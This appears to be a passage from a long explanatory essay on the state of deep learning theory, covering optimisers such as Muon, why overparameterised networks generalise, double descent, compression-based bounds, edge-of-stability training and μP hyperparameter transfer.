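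Theorists have made some progress on why Muon is fast. Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *When and Why Muon Wins* that under the usual assumptions, no method can beat gradient descent in the worst case. They proved that Muon has an advantage under different assumptions, which account for the matrix structure of the layers and the random error in slopes estimated from only a batch of examples. The advantage grows when this error is concentrated in a few directions. They measured concentrated error in language models, where Muon helped a lot, and evenly spread error in a small image network, where it made almost no difference to the final result. In a language model with 1.34 billion parameters, Muon reached a loss of 3.22, against 6.22 for gradient descent with a running average.

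This theory predicts when Muon should and should not help, and the experiments match its predictions. But it compares Muon with gradient descent, while people who train language models usually choose between Muon and Adam. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) proves that Muon, Adam and gradient descent with a running average all converge at the same rate, so that result gives no reason to prefer any of them.

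It is also unclear how Muon affects the finished model. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that Muon gains speed by avoiding places where gradient descent slows down, but loses gradient descent's tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In their experiments, Muon had difficulty finding structure shared by several tasks. Another paper is titled *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). Both papers could be right, because the first compares Muon with gradient descent and the second compares it with Adam, but together they give an engineer little idea of what to expect from a new model.

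Simon and colleagues list what makes a good optimiser among the field's open problems, and call the answer "fundamentally unclear". They also count Muon among the optimisers that had a theoretical motivation. Its inventors were guided by an idea about matrices, so "trial and error" is too crude a description of how they found it.

### Scoring present practice

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they still write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". Whether they are right depends on what separates science from alchemy. They think a mature theory should, among other things, make predictions that experiments can check, cover the various aspects of training in a single framework, and have clearly stated limits. The table adds some basic requirements of experimental work.

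| Criterion | Alchemy | Deep learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish their methods | Often in code, or not at all | Partly: some companies publish detailed recipes, others keep them secret |
| Other people can repeat the results | Sometimes | Mostly for small networks, rarely for the largest because of the cost |
| Experiments isolate causes | Rarely | Yes, when researchers take the trouble |
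| Researchers drop refuted explanations | Slowly | Yes, though some go untested for years |
| Researchers can predict results | For familiar recipes | Partly: small runs help predict the loss of larger ones and some of the best hyperparameters, but not whether a new idea will work |
| A sound theory connects the findings | No | Only in pieces |
| Researchers know where a method will fail | Rarely | Rarely |

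Deep learning does well on the experimental criteria and badly on the theoretical ones. It is already an empirical science in that researchers can test their beliefs and sometimes give them up. "Alchemy" is a fair description of how people design and train the largest models, because they combine many methods that nobody can fully explain and that they can seldom afford to test separately. LeCun's word, "engineering", is a little generous, because a structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, while DeepSeek's engineers had no comparable way to predict their loss spikes.

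Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, revived the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They argue that plans for making a superintelligence safe are still hopeful recipes, and that people would not get a second attempt if the first failed.

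Yudkowsky and Soares need to show more than that researchers lack a theory of deep learning. Trial and error has worked well in the field because a failed training run wastes only time and money, and developers can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that developers could not recover from a failure with a superintelligence in the same way, and that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over. Their opponents cannot rely only on the success of present methods, since the alchemists' success with dyes and glass was no evidence that they could make gold.

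## Why trained networks work on data they have not seen

Trained networks usually generalise well, even though gradient descent minimises only the training loss. Classical statistics gave good reasons to expect them to generalise poorly, and researchers still disagree about how much of this success they can explain.

### The classical account

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling's height on ten days and wants a formula for its height on other days. A straight line will miss most of the ten measurements slightly. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all of them, but it may swing wildly in between, because it fits the measurement errors as well as the growth. Statisticians call this overfitting. In the classical account, adding parameters first reduces a model's error on new data, because the model can capture more of the real pattern. Adding more then increases the error,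 because the model starts to capture noise. A graph of error against model size is therefore U-shaped. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

The simplest mathematical form of this warning counts hypotheses. A hypothesis is one complete candidate model, such as a network with every parameter set to a particular value. If someone picks a hypothesis before seeing the data, the n training examples work like an opinion poll, and the chance that they understate its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks a hypothesis after seeing the data, and among many candidates a bad one can do well by luck. With |H| candidates, the chance that the examples are this misleading about any of them is at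 most |H| times as large. Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, so it guarantees nothing about data from a different source.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.011, so the true error is almost certainly within 1.1 percentage points of the training error. A network with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 52,780,864 possible settings. With the same δ and number of examples, the square root is about 19, which allows a gap of 1,900 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this guarantee rules nothing out, and theorists call it "vacuous". Reducing the allowed gap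 to ten points would take about 1.8 billion examples.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment that made it hard to dismiss a vacuous bound as the result of crude counting. The counting would be crude if gradient descent could reach only a small, well-behaved fraction of the settings being counted. They took the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained the same networks in the same way as on the true labels. The random labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising.

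| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

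Guessing would score 10% on the test. Memorising the random labels took longer than learning the true ones, but only by a small factor. The networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

Small Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels, although the architecture, size and optimiser were the same. No quantity that depends only on the network and the training method can explain that difference, which rules out three standard explanations. VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a set of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models can fit random labels, and these networks fit them almost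 perfectly. Uniform stability measures how much swapping one training example could change the result in the worst case, whatever the labels are.

Another standard explanation was regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped pictures. Small Inception scored 89.05% on the true labels with both measures and 85.75% with neither, so they helped, but the network generalised without them.

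The experiment showed that the classical explanation of good generalisation failed, because these networks generalised without meeting its conditions. It did not refute any theorem. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical results give a guarantee that holds even for the worst possible data, and that a model without this guarantee may still do well on the data it is actually given.

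### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues then tested what happens to the U-shaped curve as models keep growing. They built models from fixed random waves, with one adjustable coefficient per wave, and fitted them to 10,000 handwritten digits. As they added waves, error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 waves, one for each example. At that size the model could only barely fit all the examples and was useless as a classifier. With still more waves the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. They called this shape double descent.

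| Model size | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | High | High |
| Moderate | Lower | Low, at the bottom of the U |
| Just large enough to fit every example | Zero | Very high, at the peak |
| Much larger | Zero | Low again, often lower than before |

A similar curve appeared in a neural network with one hidden layer, with a peak near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of digits (4,000) times the number of classes (ten). It also appeared in random forests, which average many decision trees and are not neural networks.

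A made-up case with one training example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the target is 1, and the model has one parameter, which multiplies a weak signal of 0.1. The parameter has to be 10, so if the signal is off by 0.1 in a new case, the prediction is off by 1. If the model also has a second parameter, which multiplies a strong signal of 1, infinitely many pairs of parameters fit the target exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.099 and 0.990, and the same error in the weak signal then changes the prediction by only about 0.01. Gradient descent finds this pair if it starts from zero, and Zhang and colleagues discuss the general result for linear models. At the peak, by contrast, only one set of coefficients fits the data, even if those coefficients are very large.

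Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, reproduced the curve in modern image networks and in translation models built on the transformer, the architecture most language models use. They argued that error on new data peaks when the number of training examples is about the most that the whole training procedure can fit. Longer training raises that number, so error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. More data can hurt by moving a model to its peak, and some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. Wrong labels made the peak higher, but it sometimes appeared without them. They said the mechanism in deep networks was still an open question.

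One way to analyse the curve is to split a model's error into bias, the error left after averaging over many possible training sets, and variance, how much the model changes from one training set to another. According to *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, bias falls steadily as parameters are added, while variance rises and then falls. This describes the curve's peak but doesn't explain why variance then falls.

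Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested whether the double descent peak comes from relying on a single network. They trained image networks on random labels, where the best possible answer gives each of the ten classes a 10% chance and has a loss of ln 10, about 2.303. Near the peak, ordinary networks were confidently wrong, with an average loss of 8.659, which corresponds to giving the right label a chance of about 1 in 5,800. When they sampled 80 networks using a noisier form of gradient descent and averaged the predictions, the loss was 2.303. But when they averaged 16 ordinary networks, the loss still rose between two widths near the peak, so the sampling method probably matters as well as the averaging.

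Double descent may have little direct relevance to chatbots. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it. Large language models also tend to have more training data than parameters. For example, DeepSeek's larger model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Double descent matters mainly because it showed that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of overfitting.

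### A preference for simple functions

If many networks fit the training data perfectly and most of them would fail on new data, something must favour the ones that work. The leading answer is a built-in bias towards simple functions, which researchers often compare to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The clearest measurements come from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They set a small network's parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far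 more often than complicated ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, but the chance of getting any particular one roughly halves, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference by starting from larger random weights. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the version with the weaker preference did much worse. A learner with no preference, which picked at random among all functions that fitted the training half, did no better than chance. When the target was very complicated, every learner did badly. Changing the strength of the preference changed the results, which is good evidence that the preference helps to cause generalisation. The experiment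 also shows that the preference helps only if the data have simple patterns.

These networks were tiny, and even for them simplicity had to be measured indirectly. Most theorists would like to define it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, but no program can compute this in general. Mingard and colleagues instead used a method like the one in file compression software, which gives a low score to a string with many repetitions.

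For large networks, researchers have several candidates for the relevant kind of simplicity, including small weights, smooth outputs and "flatness", which means that the loss changes little when the parameters move. Two networks can compute the same function but differ in the size of their weights and in flatness. In the two-parameter network that training left at w₁ = 1.10 and w₂ = 1.35, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes no output, but it raises the sum of the squared weights from 3.0 to 5.3. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, calls finding the right complexity measure for different kinds of network "a challenging puzzle", so for now "simplicity" partly means whatever makes the chosen networks work.

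Researchers also disagree about where the preference comes from. In the linear example it comes from gradient descent, but Mingard and colleagues found a preference before any training. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the data, and that network generalised about as well as a trained one. He concludes that networks that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible parameters than networks that fit the data but fail on new data.

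### From compression to a guarantee

A small change to the classical bound turns a preference into a guarantee. Instead of treating all hypotheses equally, someone assigns each one a weight before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. If a hypothesis compresses to a file of C bits, its weight can be roughly 2^(−C), and the bound becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

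The allowed gap now depends on the compressed size of the network that training found, not on the number of possible networks. Small Inception takes up 52.8 million bits uncompressed. If it could be compressed to 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) without changing its answers, the allowed gap would be 24 percentage points, which is loose but still informative.

This bound also separates true labels from random ones. If a network has memorised 50,000 random labels, anyone with the network and the pictures can recover them all. The labels contain about 166,000 bits, so the network's file almost certainly can't be much smaller than that. The bound then allows a gap of at least 107 points, which guarantees nothing, as it should for a network that learned nothing general.

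Wilson reports a guarantee, with 95% probability, of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. But Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that the best bounds for image networks depend on heavily altering the training procedure to make the network compressible. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million parameters, but these also depended on compression, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues got useful bounds for models that people actually used, up to Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, by counting tokens instead of whole documents as examples.

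*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter after compression and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The loss on training text is about 2, and the upper bound on the loss for unseen text is at most about 1.8 higher.

| | Loss per token | Typical probability given to the right token |
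|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 2 | 1 in 7 |
| Guaranteed by the bound | At most about 3.8 | 1 in 45 |
| Random guessing | About 11 | 1 in 50,000 |

The guarantee rules out pure memorisation, but it allows a much larger gap between performance on training text and on new text than the tiny one people usually observe. It is stronger for larger models, because their losses vary less from token to token and their parameters compress better. Like the bound from Lotfi and colleagues, it covers only new continuations of contexts that were in the training text, and it applies to a compressed and slightly blurred version of the model.

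Other recent bounds are even looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss of at most 13.60 bits per token for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. A model with a loss of 13.60 bits would give the right token a probability of about 1 in 12,000, which is too low to be useful.

### Whether generalisation needs a new theory

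Wilson thinks these results remove most of the mystery. In his view, understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour with a polynomial that has powers of x up to 150. Its loss includes a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The polynomial can memorise pure noise, using its high powers to fit every point exactly, but it doesn't memorise when a simple pattern will do. If the points lie on a straight line, it uses only its low powers and draws a line. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, matches the networks' behaviour on pictures with partly random labels. He traces double descent back to at least 1989. He recommends allowing very flexible models with a "soft" preference for simple solutions,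 instead of forbidding complicated solutions.

Wilson argues persuasively that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. But his polynomial is biased toward low powers because he wrote a penalty on high ones, and nobody wrote a penalty like it for deep networks. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

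Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the classical bound depends on how many hypotheses there are, not on how simple each one is. A list of 1,000 very complicated networks, fixed in advance, gets the same 1.1-point guarantee as a list of 1,000 straight lines. Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual network that training selects, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation without further assumptions. They think calling the network simple makes an unproven assumption about the data look like a familiar principle.

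Compression bounds are theorems about individual networks, so they seem to be a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are useful only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights, and nothing in the theorem makes that likely. The weights also depend on the choice of language, because a function that is short to write in one programming language may be long in another. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for an enormous file, but a few thousand extra bits would matter a lot for a network compressed to 8,000 bits.

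Wilson's side can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that the theorem holds for any weights chosen in advance. So if a network compresses well, the guarantee is valid whether or not the world is simple in any deeper sense. The bound therefore justifies confidence in a finished network, but it does not explain why training produced one that compresses. Engineers have to train a network and measure its compressed size before they can calculate the bound, so it is little help in predicting whether a new training recipe will work.

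A full explanation would have to derive the preference for simplicity from the architecture and the learning rule, and show why it suits the data. Researchers have derived it for linear models, but not for deep networks in general. To explain why it suits the data, Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the idea that the world is simple, but find it too sweeping to explain much. They also discuss, without endorsing it, the narrower approach of studying one kind of data at a time. Photographs, for example, have statistical regularities that networks may be well suited to exploit. They call this approach "something of a retreat" because it gives up on a principle as general as the classical ones. They also cite evidence that the preference for simplicity in common networks suits pictures but can hurt their performance on tables of data, so there may be no single explanation for every task.

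Many theorists have changed what they are trying to prove. The research that Simon and colleagues survey prioritises accurate predictions of typical behaviour over guarantees for the worst case.

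## What theory can calculate about training

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe averages over many parameters and examples, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. They call it "learning mechanics" because mechanics studies how forces move objects, and in training the slopes of the loss move a network through the space of possible parameter settings.

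They argue that pieces of this theory already exist. Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, much as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. Treating networks as infinitely large also makes them easier to analyse. Some measurements follow simple laws, such as those relating a model's loss to its size, and people can calculate how to adjust some hyperparameters instead of searching for good values. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal patterns, which suggests a common cause. Four of the results are precise enough to compare with real networks.

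### Networks without a nonlinear function

A deep linear network has no nonlinear function, so it can compute only what a single layer could and would be bad at recognising pictures. Training it is still complicated, because its parameters multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns over time.

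The smallest example multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has to learn to multiply by some number s. If the steps are tiny, gradient descent changes the two parameters at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t is training time. Each parameter grows in proportion to the other. If both start near zero they hardly move at first, then grow quickly, then level off as ab approaches s. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

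du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the time it takes to get halfway to s from a small starting value u₀ is

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s.

With u₀ = 0.001, the network gets halfway to s = 4 at time 1.04, when it is less than 1% of the way to s = 1. It gets halfway to s = 1 at time 3.45.

A larger linear network learns many such numbers at once. The correlations between its inputs and the correct outputs form a matrix, which can be split into directions of different strengths, as Muon splits a matrix of slopes. Saxe and colleagues showed that under certain conditions the network learns each direction as if it had its own a and b, so it learns the strongest ones first. In data about living things, the strongest direction might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks reproduce much of how infants' concepts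 develop, including this move from broad distinctions to finer ones.

The order comes from depth. A one-layer network trained on the same data follows du/dt = s − u, so it gets halfway to every s at the same time. Depth therefore biases these networks towards a few strong patterns, which may help them generalise if the weak patterns are mostly noise. This is one of the few cases in which theorists can derive a bias towards simplicity from the learning rule.

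Saxe and colleagues tested their formula against a nonlinear network trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each, related like the members of a family tree. The network learned the patterns at roughly the times the formula gave, though the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the task. They also calculated that a very deep linear network can take only a fixed amount longer to train than a shallow one if it starts with the right weights, and they found a practical way to choose such weights at random.

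Their exact timings are derived for uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that line up with the data, although small random weights give similar results. More fundamentally, no linear network can learn even a simple rule such as "answer yes if exactly one of two switches is on". The theory helps explain why loss curves have plateaus and sudden drops, and why networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but we can't use it to predict which nonlinear functions a language model will learn, or when.

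### Very wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to keep the nonlinear function and make the layers infinitely wide. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that training then becomes a linear problem.

Their analysis starts from how training on one example affects the output for another. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how strongly each parameter affects the output for input x. The neural tangent kernel compares two of these lists:

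K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is large for two pictures when the same parameters affect the network's answers to both in the same way. Correcting the answer for one picture then also changes the answer for the other. In an ordinary network, K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network, K stays fixed and can be calculated from the architecture and the scale of the starting weights.

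With squared error as the loss, the network's mistakes then split into independent parts, each shrinking in proportion to e^(−λt). The rates λ depend on K and the training inputs, so a theorist can calculate them before training starts. At t = 5, a part with λ = 1 has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, while a part with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. This may explain why stopping training early reduces overfitting, since the slow parts may be mostly noise.

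K stays fixed because each parameter in a very wide network barely has to change. Suppose the output adds up the contributions of n neurons and divides by √n. The slope for each output weight is then about 1/√n, so one update changes each weight by about 1/√n. Together, these n changes shift the output by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 neurons, weights that started at around 1 change by only about 0.01, while the output changes by about 1. Researchers call this "lazy" training because the network fits the data while its internal features barely change.

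If we divide by n instead of √n and make the step size n times larger, each weight moves by about 1, and the output still changes by about 1. In this "rich" training, neurons come to respond to different things as the network learns.

This distinction also applies to networks of ordinary width. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate one with three. Whether it learned features depended on the number they multiplied its output by, which has no effect on what functions the network can represent. When the number was 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three neurons used. When it was 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

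Lazy training is easier to calculate than rich training, in which networks learn features. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can predict the error of lazily trained networks on new data, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little more on a narrower task) is close to lazy. But most successful networks learn features, so the lazy theory often overestimates how much training data they need. Theorists can solve rich training only in special cases, such as some two-layer networks, and they have no general solvable model in which both the training and the learned function are nonlinear.

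All of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Nobody has proved it, and it would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit they could not get otherwise.

### The edge of stability

Mathematicians have long known how large a step gradient descent can safely take in a simple bowl-shaped loss. Let x be the distance from the bottom and λ the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. The loss is ½λx² and its slope is λx, so an update with step size η gives

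new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps to the other side of the bowl and lands further from the bottom each time. With a step size η of 0.01, this happens when λ is greater than 200.

| Curvature λ | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of the error after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
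| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 250 | −1.5 | 58 |

A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Textbooks advise keeping the step size, η, below 2 divided by the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reported that networks train well even when the step size doesn't stay below this limit. In its experiments, the sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run.

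The researchers saw this in image networks of many designs and in a small language model. In one test, they trained with a threshold of 200, then cut the step size so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness, which had stayed near 200, immediately began to rise and stopped near 300. Avoiding the edge would have made training much slower. When they trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would therefore have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 updates.

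The experiments did not explain why training did not blow up. Later theorists explained this with a term that the bowl calculation leaves out. Suppose the curvature is itself a parameter, y, so that the loss is ½yx². Its slope with respect to y is ½x², which is positive whichever side of the bowl x is on. Gradient descent therefore lowers y whenever x is bouncing, and larger bounces lower it more. At a step size of 0.01, a bounce of 10 lowers the curvature by 0.5 per step and a bounce of 40 lowers it by 8. Once the curvature falls back below the threshold, the bounces shrink. The same feedback operates in a real network, where bouncing along the sharpest direction pushes the parameters towards flatter places.

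Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this explanation into numerical predictions. Individual bounces can be chaotic, so they calculated the average path through them. When one direction is bouncing, the path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w stands for the parameters, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. The last term is the push towards flatter places. They did not need to simulate the bounces to find σ², because only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η.

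They tested the method on six kinds of small network, including a transformer, and the method usually predicted the path of the parameters, the smoothed loss and the size of the bounces accurately. They also applied it to RMSProp, which is Adam without its running average of slopes. Bouncing makes slopes larger in sharp directions, so by dividing its steps by the recent size of the slopes, RMSProp adjusts them to the curvature without measuring it. In a simplified version of RMSProp that uses one step size for all the parameters, a higher step-size setting often slowed training at first, because it pushed harder towards flatter places. Later it sped training up, because the optimiser could take larger steps there.

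This is probably the best example so far of a theory that predicts how realistic networks train, but Cohen and colleagues supported it with experiments, not a proof. It covers only training that uses the whole dataset for every update. Large models train on batches, and the sharpness then does not always settle at a fixed value. The predictions get worse with large step sizes, with the common function that replaces negative values with zero, and with the usual loss for language models. The calculations also require too much computing power for large networks, though Cohen and colleagues expect the theory to hold there too. The theory could not have predicted the loss spikes in DeepSeek's training run, which used batches and a different optimiser.

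No one knows in general why sharpness rises in the first place. The neural tangent kernel doesn't explain it, because sharpness hardly changes in very wide networks trained in the lazy regime. Rigorous results exist for simpler cases. For example, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

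### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The best step size for a small network usually isn't the best for a large one. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening the layers of an image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons changed the best step size by roughly a factor of ten. Searching for the best settings on the large model may be far too expensive.

This happens because the usual settings make some layers change too fast as width grows. Consider a linear network that multiplies its input by n weights, U, then multiplies each result by one of n more weights, V, and adds everything up. One update adds a multiple of U to V, so the new output includes the sum of the squares of all the weights in U. If the weights have a typical size of 1, that sum is about 100 for 100 neurons and 10,000 for 10,000 neurons. Using a smaller step for the whole network would keep the output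 from growing with width, but other layers would then hardly learn, including the layer in a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, sets how each layer's starting weights and step size should change with the network's width. With the optimiser Adam, if a network is made 16 times as wide, the step sizes of the hidden and output layers are divided by 16 and the input layer's stays the same. These rules come from the theory of infinitely wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, any scaling that lets a network learn without diverging leads to either lazy or rich training, and μP leads to rich training.

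With these rules, the best settings stay almost the same as the network gets wider, so engineers can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-3, from OpenAI.

| Large model | Small model used for the search | Cost of the search | Loss with copied settings | Loss with original settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
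| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million parameters | About one training run of BERT-large | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, the version with 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million parameters | 7% of one training run | 1.98 | 2.03 |

The BERT search tried 256 combinations of settings, which would have taken up to 256 full training runs on the large model. When the researchers copied settings to it without using μP, training failed. In the GPT-3 experiment, some of the improvement may have come from two other differences between the models being compared. The model with the copied settings encoded the positions of words differently, because of a mistake, and stored numbers more precisely, because of technical problems.

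*Tensor Programs V* also lists the method's limits. Settings that control overfitting do not transfer, since the right amount of regularisation depends on the dataset as well as the model. The theory covers changes in width, but the evidence that settings transfer across depth, batch size and training length comes only from experiments. Engineers still have to search for good settings on the small model, because μP specifies only how to scale those settings.

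The method is useful because, in practice, the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. A small model can therefore have the same best settings as the large one, while the large one is still worth training for its lower loss. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why the settings stop changing first, and Simon and colleagues describe only partial explanations since then.

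Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, wrote in a 2026 blog post that μP is "now used in production-scale LLM training", but did not name any models. Even so, μP is the clearest case of the theory saving engineers money.

### The case against learning mechanics

Researchers have been trying to develop a theory of deep learning for decades, but Simon and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean no theory exists. They point out that deep learning became successful fairly recently, that theorists can now test ideas in quick experiments, and that many physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field. They add that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Work on the edge of stability supports their point about experiments. Researchers described the phenomenon clearly in 2021, and within a few years others had explained the feedback behind it and used it to predict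 whole training runs. But this shows only that theorists can solve a well-defined problem, and many of the important problems in deep learning are still poorly defined.

Another objection is that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off. In the meantime they hope for useful "local theories" of its parts, and μP shows that this is possible. But the local theories do not yet form a single theory. The exact solution for deep linear networks assumes tiny steps, while the edge of stability appears only with larger ones, so engineers can't simply combine the two to predict how a transformer will train.

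Some sceptics think researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of training. By a well-known theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible dataset, so networks must succeed because real data have some special structure. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers need both theories, which seems right, because the same theorem implies that the learner must also suit the data. A table that only stores its training examples cannot generalise from any dataset. Still, the sceptics have identified a real weakness in the current results, which don't describe what makes English text or photographs learnable. The solution for linear networks reduces the data to a matrix of correlations, Cohen and colleagues' equations take the loss as given, and the rules of μP depend on a network's width but not on what it is learning.

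AI systems may also work out a theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. Their prediction about who will make the breakthroughs could easily be wrong. The oversight argument does not depend on that prediction, but it gives people a reason to learn the theory, not necessarily to discover it themselves.

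Some critics in AI safety research welcomed the 2026 paper but thought its title was overstated. They think it makes a stronger case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. They say the research has mostly explained things people had already observed, that engineers who train language models have found little use for it, and that even μP could have come from experiments or a toy model.

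The complaint that these results explain known facts is only partly fair. People had already seen networks train at the edge of stability, but Cohen and colleagues then predicted the course of particular training runs. A small linear network is enough to show the main idea of μP, but that isn't a defect, because a theory people can grasp from a simple example is easier to use. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer because, of the four results, only μP has produced a large, measured saving on language models.

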